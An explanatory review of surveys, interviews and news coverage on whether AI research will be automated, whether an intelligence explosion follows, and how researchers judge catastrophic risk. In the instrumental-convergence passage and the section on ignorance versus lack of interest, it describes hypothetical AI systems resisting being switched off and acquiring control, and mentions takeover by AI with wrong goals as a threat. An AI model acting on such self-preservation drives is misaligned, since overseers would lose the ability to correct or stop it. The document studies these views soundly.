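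The misses are more relevant to LEAP's date for AGI than to the date for HLMI, because the institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, at which AI has improved more slowly. But they don't show how much earlier than 2050 LEAP's date should be. The institute hopes to learn more from its most accurate forecasters. The top quarter of superforecasters had predicted a score of at least 60% on the programming test by 2030. Once enough questions have resolved, Karger and his colleagues can check whether the people who did best also expect AGI sooner.

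## Interviews and a small survey on why researchers disagree

Most surveys record what AI researchers expect but not their reasons. Severin Field has led two smaller studies that look for the reasons. He, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger published a set of 25 interviews in March 2026, and his earlier survey asked 111 people about catastrophic risk. Programmes that support AI safety research paid for both studies, and some of the participants came through those programmes.

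### How Field and colleagues chose and questioned people

Field and colleagues looked for people who had already thought about machines taking over AI research. They found seven in the literature, reached ten through contacts, and recruited eight from workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. One workshop was about models that improve themselves without human supervision. The interviewers also asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

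The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what companies would do with such systems and how dangerous they might be. The interviewers also asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027 by taking over its own development. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* gives a sceptic's case against that timetable.

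Some questions were leading. After defining an intelligence explosion, the interviewers asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" Sixteen transcripts contain some scepticism about explosive growth, and the second question probably prompted part of it. The interviewers also asked whether automated AI research might amplify other risks, and 18 participants said it would.

Field sorted the transcripts by theme, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified people's positions for the charts. No second person checked the sorting for consistency, so the counts could easily be off by a few people.

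A small sample can turn up most of the common arguments. If a tenth of all AI researchers accepted some argument, 25 interviews with randomly chosen researchers would miss it only 7% of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07). But a sample that small gives only a rough estimate of how common a view is. If half of the 25 held a view, the margin of error for the whole field would be about twenty points either way, even with random selection. Field and colleagues' selection method adds an error of unknown size, and they don't claim to have found a consensus.

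### What the 25 expected

The counts below come from the paper and from Field's later essay about the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026).

| View | Participants |
|---|---|
| AI will progress from coding help to independent research | 17 of 25 |
| Current trends will continue until AI matches human AI researchers | 12 of 21 with a clear view |
| Some doubt about explosive growth | 16 of 25 |
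| Recursive self-improvement won't happen | 1 or 2 of 25 |
| Automated AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |

The 17 described much the same path. Coding assistants would get better but still need supervision, then AI would do parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally AI would run whole research projects by itself. A professor in China thought humans would by then be the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them.

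Field and colleagues don't tally participants' dates, but a few of the quotations include one. A research scientist at a leading AI company assumed that the length of software tasks AI can complete would double every four months, and guessed that five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a working week. Counting from September 2025, that would be about May 2027. Progress has since been faster. By May 2026, METR's estimate had already reached at least 16 hours, at most 1.3 doublings short of 40. A PhD student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within one or two years, but doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of the field.

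There is also no count of participants who expected an intelligence explosion. All but two were comfortable discussing one as the natural consequence of automating AI research, and 16 expressed doubts, so at least 14 did both. Someone who thinks an explosion would follow naturally but sees several things that could stop it might well have answered "about even", the median answer to the AI Impacts question about the argument for an explosion.

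### Feedback against diminishing returns

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts with human labour. The company scientist who counted doublings said that human time is now a key constraint on progress, but will stop being one once models can judge their own answers well enough. Field adds that companies can easily train models to program, because they can check whether a program runs.

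People who expect diminishing returns accept the feedback loop, but they think new ideas become harder to find. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Field and colleagues cite as a critic, has made this kind of argument. A simple model shows how the two forces compete. Suppose that better software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same computers, and that the quality of the software grows as total research effort raised to a power r. Doubling the software then requires 2^(1/r) times as much total research, but twice as many researchers are doing it. So

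time for the next doubling = time for this one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 9.5 months and the third 7.5, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.8, the second takes 14 months and the third 17, so progress keeps slowing.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1. It concludes that the first systems to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, without additional computers.

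The estimate uses the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort, but computing power also grew quickly over the same years. If some of the progress came from more computing power, r would be lower in a world where only the number of researchers grows. Daniel Eth co-wrote both Forethought's analysis and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 cited in the latter are not fully independent support.

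### Computing power and slow experiments

Eleven participants named computing power as a possible limit, more than named any other. Some of them considered it an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others considered it a physical barrier to explosive growth. Five named data, which one company scientist thought might limit how far self-improvement could go.

Computing matters partly because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose that waiting takes up 30% of the time a research project needs, and that AI makes everything else a hundred times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of only

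1 / (0.3 + 0.7/100) ≈ 3.3

Even infinitely fast AI researchers could not exceed roughly that speed-up. A tenfold speed-up, the size AI Impacts asked about, would require waiting to take up less than 10% of the time.

Someone who expects an explosion can reply that the 30% isn't fixed. A better researcher might learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, or skip experiments that wouldn't have worked. Whether AI can do this depends on its research judgment, the subject that most divided the participants.

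### Research judgment

Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what is worth trying, and often expected the second to be harder for machines. Many called the missing ability creativity or taste. Two thought the real difficulty was validation, because AI can already generate plenty of ideas but has to tell the good ones from the bad. The PhD student who doubted that models could change the field's direction argued that research ideas have a "long tail", with most mediocre and a few enormously important. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, and even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise an exceptional idea in advance.

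Companies also can't easily train a model on this skill because, as Field points out, no answer key shows which hypotheses will turn out to be promising. Those who saw a clear path thought current models differed from great researchers in degree, so more training would close the gap. The doubters thought the difference was one of kind and that closing the gap would require a breakthrough.

Earlier studies found the same distinction. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) found that the eight people interviewed considered engineering easier to automate than generating ideas. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey forecast an even chance that AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and an even chance that it could research and write one within 19. The seven-year difference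 roughly indicates how much harder they thought the judgment was.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who expects faster progress, also separates engineering from creative ideas. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), he argues from public information that everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development is in place. He says that if scaling trends continue, people should prepare for models to become creative enough to replace human researchers. So Clark and many of the doubters agree about what AI can nearly do now, but disagree about whether the trend will extend to creative work.

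New evidence may not resolve the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. CSET explains that the competing views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same data can fit several of them. For example, Anthropic reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though it says this probably doesn't make them eight times as productive. Someone who expects acceleration can see the start of a feedback loop in that figure, but a sceptic would expect the same figure, having never thought that writing code was the hard part. Evidence that AI reliably picks better experiments than experienced researchers would be more useful. One participant from a large technology company said that progress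 on such a test, in areas the model had not trained on, might change their mind.

### Company and university researchers

Participants at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while the academics had more varied views and several saw major obstacles. Some participants didn't fit this pattern. One professor, who expected AI to improve itself by searching through the many settings used in training, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A company scientist rejected the "all or nothing" idea that somebody will one day get self-improvement working, and expected gradual change.

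The two groups also differed in how often they talked about the subject. Everyone interviewed at the companies said they regularly discussed recursive improvement, and some said their leaders encouraged this. Among the academics, one student said that most AI researchers don't think about the problem. Daniela Rus had similarly said in 2015 that the singularity rarely came up. Another student thought that people who raised the subject at a university risked being seen as crackpots. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough.

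Most participants said their colleagues thought as they did, which may explain why researchers don't realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 people in 2023 how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot", although the individual forecasts covered a very wide range. If people judge the typical researcher by the colleagues they talk to, a company scientist and a professor can both feel close to the middle of the field.

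Participants attributed the divide to the kind of people who join companies, what staff see there, and the companies' need to impress investors, which encourages exaggeration.

The four former company researchers had seen the progress from inside but no longer worked for the companies, so their views are a small test of whether inside experience explains the disagreement. If it were the whole explanation, they should have agreed with current staff, but Field and colleagues describe their views on the path to automated research as mixed. Some may have left because they had doubts, others may still own shares, and what they saw may be out of date. Four people are too few to tell which of these factors mattered.

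The divide between academics and company staff may grow if companies keep the models that can do AI research for internal use. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, ten expected this and four expected a full public release. Most of the others expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version. If the ten are right, academics will form their opinions from systems that are months behind the ones company staff use.

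The interviews also hint at differences between countries. The professor in China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about applications. In the AI Impacts surveys, however, graduates of Asian universities gave earlier dates for HLMI than graduates of universities elsewhere. Both could be true, but the professor's account is one person's impression.

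Company and university researchers can at least agree on the question. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark, and academics such as Andrew Barto and Dawn Song co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues about what would follow if an intelligence explosion happened. Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that reported scepticism about an explosion in 2009, is also a co-author, but that doesn't show that he now expects one.

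### The 2025 survey on catastrophic risk

Field's earlier study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), was more about the danger of AI than the speed of its progress. Field wanted to explain why the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, or "P(doom)", at 99% while Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. The published results are ratings of agreement with nine statements, not probabilities.

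Field emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 answers, a response rate of about 10%. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to around 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the study.

The main results come from fewer than 111 people. Field reports that 66.3% of his respondents worked in academia, 16.3% in industry, 9.3% in AI safety and 8.1% in other occupations, which fits 57, 14, 8 and 7 people, or 86 in total. He also reports that only 87 people reached the last third of the questionnaire. The safety researchers' average answers are all whole numbers divided by seven, so those averages probably come from seven people.

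The best-known result is that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the body of the paper). About 85 people answered, so the margin of error is around nine points, not counting any bias in who replied. The statement is easy to accept, because agreeing doesn't require a view on how likely a catastrophe is or whether superintelligence would cause it. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. And 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

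Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific, technical and mathematical research than the best human scientists, and 27% thought that existing machine-learning methods could produce it. In the AAAI survey, 76% similarly doubted that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, although the wording differed.

### Who had heard of instrumental convergence

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same means. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to run a warehouse would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could do its job afterwards.

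At least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, although the abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it. The 21% are the people who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Many people may also know the idea without the name, since 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with a term from outside safety research, as 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory, or had only heard of it.

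Field's main finding is that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the safety terms. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

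Field calls the relationship strong, but a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity with instrumental convergence made no statistically significant difference to agreement with the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which is the statement closest to Achenbach's "premature".

The seven safety researchers probably produce much of the pattern. They know the terms from their work, and many chose that work because they were worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for the academics. If their knowledge of the term were two standard deviations above everyone else's, and familiarity made no difference among the others, the safety researchers alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17, which is most of what Field found.

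### Ignorance or lack of interest

Field suggests that many sceptics are calm because they have seen only caricatures of the argument, such as the *Terminator* films, and would worry more if they knew the technical work. This is plausible for some of them. Someone who thinks an off switch solves the problem may never have considered that a capable system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from using it.

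Lack of concern could also cause the unfamiliarity. Someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to read about instrumental convergence, and would show up in the survey as both unfamiliar and unconcerned. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most machine-learning researchers assume by default that AI will go well, without being confident that it will, and see no need to change anything until the evidence is overwhelming. People who think this way would not go looking for the arguments about risk. However, the post is an advocate's impression of the field, written to explain why others don't share the writer's concern.

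As part of his survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages and asked for their views before and after. Three were warnings, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the passages.

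If unconcerned researchers were calm only because they hadn't heard the argument, reading Russell should have made some difference. But only about 22 people read each passage, too few to detect a modest effect, and the reading took less than five minutes, far less than it takes to learn the literature. The experiment is therefore evidence against only the simplest version of Field's explanation. The 2023 AI Impacts survey is also evidence against it, since people who had thought little about the subject were about as worried as the whole sample.

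Lack of interest therefore fits the evidence somewhat better than ignorance does, though each probably describes some researchers. A better test would randomly select a large group from a bigger pool of unconcerned researchers, have them spend several hours studying the strongest arguments on both sides, and compare their views with those of the rest of the pool a year later.

Researchers would still disagree a lot even if they all knew the safety arguments well. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, who know these arguments as well as anyone. Many named a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals as the main threat. But the experts were split on many of the important questions, and the interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected.

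## News polls, public letters and headlines in 2025 and 2026

The newest forecasts in the AI Impacts series date from December 2024, before automated AI research became front-page news. Since then, news organisations have polled researchers, and staff at AI companies have signed public warnings. These polls and warnings are more recent than the large surveys, but most are weaker evidence, and the press has sometimes reported them badly.

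### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the results, all respondents had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Preprints, which need no peer review, counted, so a student with one co-authored preprint could take part. Of the 103, 45 came from Europe, 27 from Asia and 22 from North America.

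Playtech doesn't report how Cybernews found these people or how many it invited, so the response rate is unknown. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of up to ten points. The timing may also have affected who replied, as the paper by Chan and colleagues on an intelligence explosion came out three days before the poll opened. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of the poll, also mentions the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who spoke of fears that humanity could disappear before the end of the decade. Researchers who had followed this news had more reason to open a questionnaire about it.

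Cybernews asked when three things would arrive:

- Recursive self-improvement, in which a system contributes to a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. Of the respondents, 26.2% thought it already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen.
- AGI, which Cybernews defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Here 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.
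- Superintelligence, a system considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. Only 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

The published figures on recursive self-improvement cover 88 of the 103 respondents. The other 15 presumably chose a date more than 25 years away or said they didn't know, and the median depends on how many gave each answer. If all 15 chose the distant date, the median answer is three to 25 years. If all 15 said they didn't know, the median of the remaining 88 is "within two years".

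Forty-eight respondents thought AGI existed or would exist within two years, and another 20 expected it in three to five, so the median respondent expected it between about 2029 and 2031. That is more than ten years before AI Impacts' date for HLMI, but Cybernews asked about a much less demanding milestone, and its respondents had seen almost two more years of progress. It is unclear from these figures how much of the difference reflects a change of opinion.

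The firmest result is that very few respondents ruled these things out. Three of the 103 said recursive self-improvement would never happen. If people with that view were a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be only about 8%. In Etzioni's 2016 poll, a quarter of respondents said superintelligence would never happen.

### What "exists already" could mean

About a quarter of the respondents said that recursive self-improvement, the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion, already exists. This was easy to accept because the definition only required a system to "contribute" to its successor, and engineers at AI companies already use the current model to write code for the next one. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the term took off on social media after Anthropic published figures on its programmers'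 productivity. Respondents who had met it in that context may have ticked "exists already" just to say that AI now does much of the programming.

The definition also requires the new version to continue the process with little human intervention. Yang, interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), gives two reasons why today's systems fall short of that. First, people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, whereas a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. Second, AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results, so Anthropic's developers have to check its code line by line. The 27 people who said "exists already" were wrong by Yang's standard but right by Ord's broader definition, which includes cases where humans do almost all the work.

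Some of them may have been thinking of AI that does research while people only supervise. Anthropic says 26% of its research and development work was done this way in August 2026, up from about 1% early in the year, according to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (정, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

Other answers suggest that respondents used "exists" loosely. Twenty-three people said that AGI already existed, but only 20 said that current methods were sufficient to reach it, so at least one person, and probably several, gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Another 27 thought current methods might be enough, and 54 thought AGI still needed a fundamental discovery. Alliancy reported that 69.6% thought superintelligence needed a breakthrough. Six people said that superintelligence already existed, although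 no system in October 2026 was clearly far ahead of the best experts across most intellectual fields.

A better question would describe something people could observe. For example, Cybernews could have asked whether any company's AI could design, train and test a better model if all the engineers took three months off. Respondents who were thinking only of coding help would have had to answer "no".

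### One poll under several headlines

Cybernews also asked how plausible it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of those who answered, 30.4% called this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Alliancy opened its article with the first two figures combined, almost two thirds. But people can call an event plausible when they give it a 5% chance. Alliancy also reports that just over four in ten gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century a chance of at least 10%, so "plausible" probably covered some low probabilities.

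When respondents had to name the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Another 28.2% chose effects on society, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and 20.4% chose AI systems with goals their designers did not intend. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

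Journalists therefore wrote different headlines, each of which fits some of the answers. Digital Journal published *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), while Alliancy reported in its headline that researchers mainly fear what people do with AI. Playtech led with the almost 40% who wanted to slow down development of the most advanced systems.

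Sandle also wrote that more than half of the researchers favoured "slowing or stopping" this development. That counts 40 people who wanted to slow it and 16 who wanted to pause it, or 54.9% of 102. Even if the sample had been random, the ten-point margin of error would be too large to show that a majority of the field agrees. "Stopping" is too strong, because the 16 had chosen a temporary pause.

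Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* carried the opposite message, and its headline continued "Our survey suggests not". It is based on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 3% of researchers named a risk to humanity's existence as their greatest worry. The page qualifies this figure by adding that a larger group worried about controlling future advanced AI. The two surveys conflict less than their headlines do. In both, when people could name only one worry, more people named misuse than loss of control. Cybernews got its alarming figure by asking about a single risk on its own.

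### Fifty answers from the Nordic countries

In November 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts on the chance that AI will cause the downfall of humanity. *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a summary by the Swedish news service Omni, gives the definition of downfall as advanced AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future.

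Some respondents considered the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and others thought far too little is known to estimate it. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg.

Omni reports no median, and readers will remember the three professors' figures. If the other 47 people had all answered 2%, three answers of 70% would have raised the average to about 6% and left the median at 2%. The three professors are also colleagues at one university who have probably discussed the subject with each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answers from three strangers would be.

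The refusals to give a number in the Nordic poll are more informative, because they show that some experts think nobody can know, although Omni doesn't say how many. AI Impacts and Müller and Bostrom asked for probabilities, so someone with this view would have had to guess or leave the question blank.

The poll is weak evidence about whether respondents expect a singularity. A respondent who expects superintelligence by 2040 and thinks it will go well would give a figure near zero. So would a respondent who is sure that superintelligence will end in disaster but doesn't expect it until 2060. People can also lose control of AI systems far short of superintelligence, for example by gradually handing decisions over to them.

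### Statements from inside the companies

The large surveys include too few people from the leading AI companies, and public statements seem an obvious way to fill that gap. Two statements in 2026 attracted particular attention.

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including some senior company researchers. One author is Dawn Song, a computer scientist whom 정 lists as a vice-president for AI research at Meta. She told the Wall Street Journal that companies now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents, because people cannot do it alone. Chan and colleagues are uncertain whether automating AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion. 정 reports their view that within two years AI could take over most research projects that now last months, but they call the extrapolations behind such dates tentative.

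Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance could support their proposals, since most have few downsides if it never comes. Companies would report how much of their research is automated, and regulators would place permanent inspectors inside them. Work that failed safety standards could be cut back or paused. Governments would also prepare for shocks to the labour market and conflicts between countries.

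*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* presents an intelligence explosion as a possibility. The Axios headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026), is also conditional. The Korean headline dropped the condition and described eminent scholars as announcing an intelligence explosion and a threat to humanity.

The other statement was the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), in The Next Web, reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the United States for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026), in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, describes the proposal as an international framework for slowing development if the risks outpace human oversight. Only Hsiao's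 headline calls the signatories researchers. The summary calls them "employees and executives", and some may work in law, sales or design.

Signatures can't replace survey data, because nobody knows how many people considered signing. If the four companies employ 3,000 AI researchers and all 1,134 signatories were among them, 38% of the researchers signed. If the companies employ 10,000 and only half of the signatories do research, about 6% signed. A letter also doesn't show whether the people who didn't sign disagreed with it, feared for a promotion or were on holiday.

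Signatures also don't show how likely people think an intelligence explosion is. Someone who gives it a 5% chance may still want a way to slow down AI development, while someone who is certain it is coming may refuse to sign because they think a slowdown would hand the lead to China. The number of signatures also depends heavily on the text. Gizmodo mentions an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. That asks for much more than a way to slow down, so a person could easily sign one and not the other.

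The letter sets a lower limit on concern inside the companies, since more than a thousand employees took the risks seriously enough to say so in public. In 2015 Achenbach wrote that full-time researchers thought such fears premature "with a few exceptions". If at least a fifth of the signatories do research, there are more than two hundred exceptions at four companies alone, though the field has also grown a great deal since 2015.

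### How a forecast changes on its way to a headline

Discover magazine has presented a survey's date for human-level AI as a date for the singularity. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the 50% year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047, but the median answers imply that a dramatic speed-up in technology would not reach a 50% chance until nine to sixteen years after HLMI. A journalist who writes "singularity by 2047" therefore dates the event about a decade or more earlier than those answers imply and presents a disputed consequence as certain.

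PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported the same survey and avoided the mistake by naming the right event, although "could" is a vague way to report a 50% chance.

Another distortion comes from mixing researchers with executives. A compilation by AIMultiple, a technology research company, lists surveys of researchers beside predictions by entrepreneurs and company heads. These people differ in what they know and what they have to gain, and they don't all mean the same thing by AGI. A range that runs from the boldest executive to the most doubtful professor therefore doesn't describe the views of any one group, though listing the predictions side by side does no harm.

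In 2025, news stories said the singularity might come "within six months". That date came from a company chief, not a survey, and the forecast was about AGI rather than the singularity. No major survey of researchers published by then had put even human-level AI earlier than 2040.

Tom Barfield's AFP story on the AAAI survey distinguished the views of AI firms from those of researchers, and The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran a version headlined *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025). Gizmodo also contrasted Big Tech with the average expert, but its article shows that executives disagree among themselves, since Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, had called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd".

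Phrases such as "as early as" and "as soon as" can mislead even when a journalist names the right people and the right event. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on 19 November 2026 by the government technology news site Nextgov, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Such a date is the early end of the range that someone considers possible. The 2023 AI Impacts forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a journalist could have accurately cited it that same month to report that machines may outdo people at every task "as soon as next year".

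Reporters also make a small study sound larger, or more unanimous, than it was. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) called the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues a survey and reported that all but two of the experts said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. That sentence omits the 16 experts who had doubts about explosive growth.

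Ramez Naam, the technology writer who collected quotations from sceptics in 2015, published a sceptical essay on recursive self-improvement, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), on the blog Noahpinion. The blog's introduction to the essay describes a "widespread belief" in a fast takeoff and a technological singularity among "AI researchers, entrepreneurs, and AI safety people". That may well be true of the three groups together, but only 29% of researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely right than wrong.
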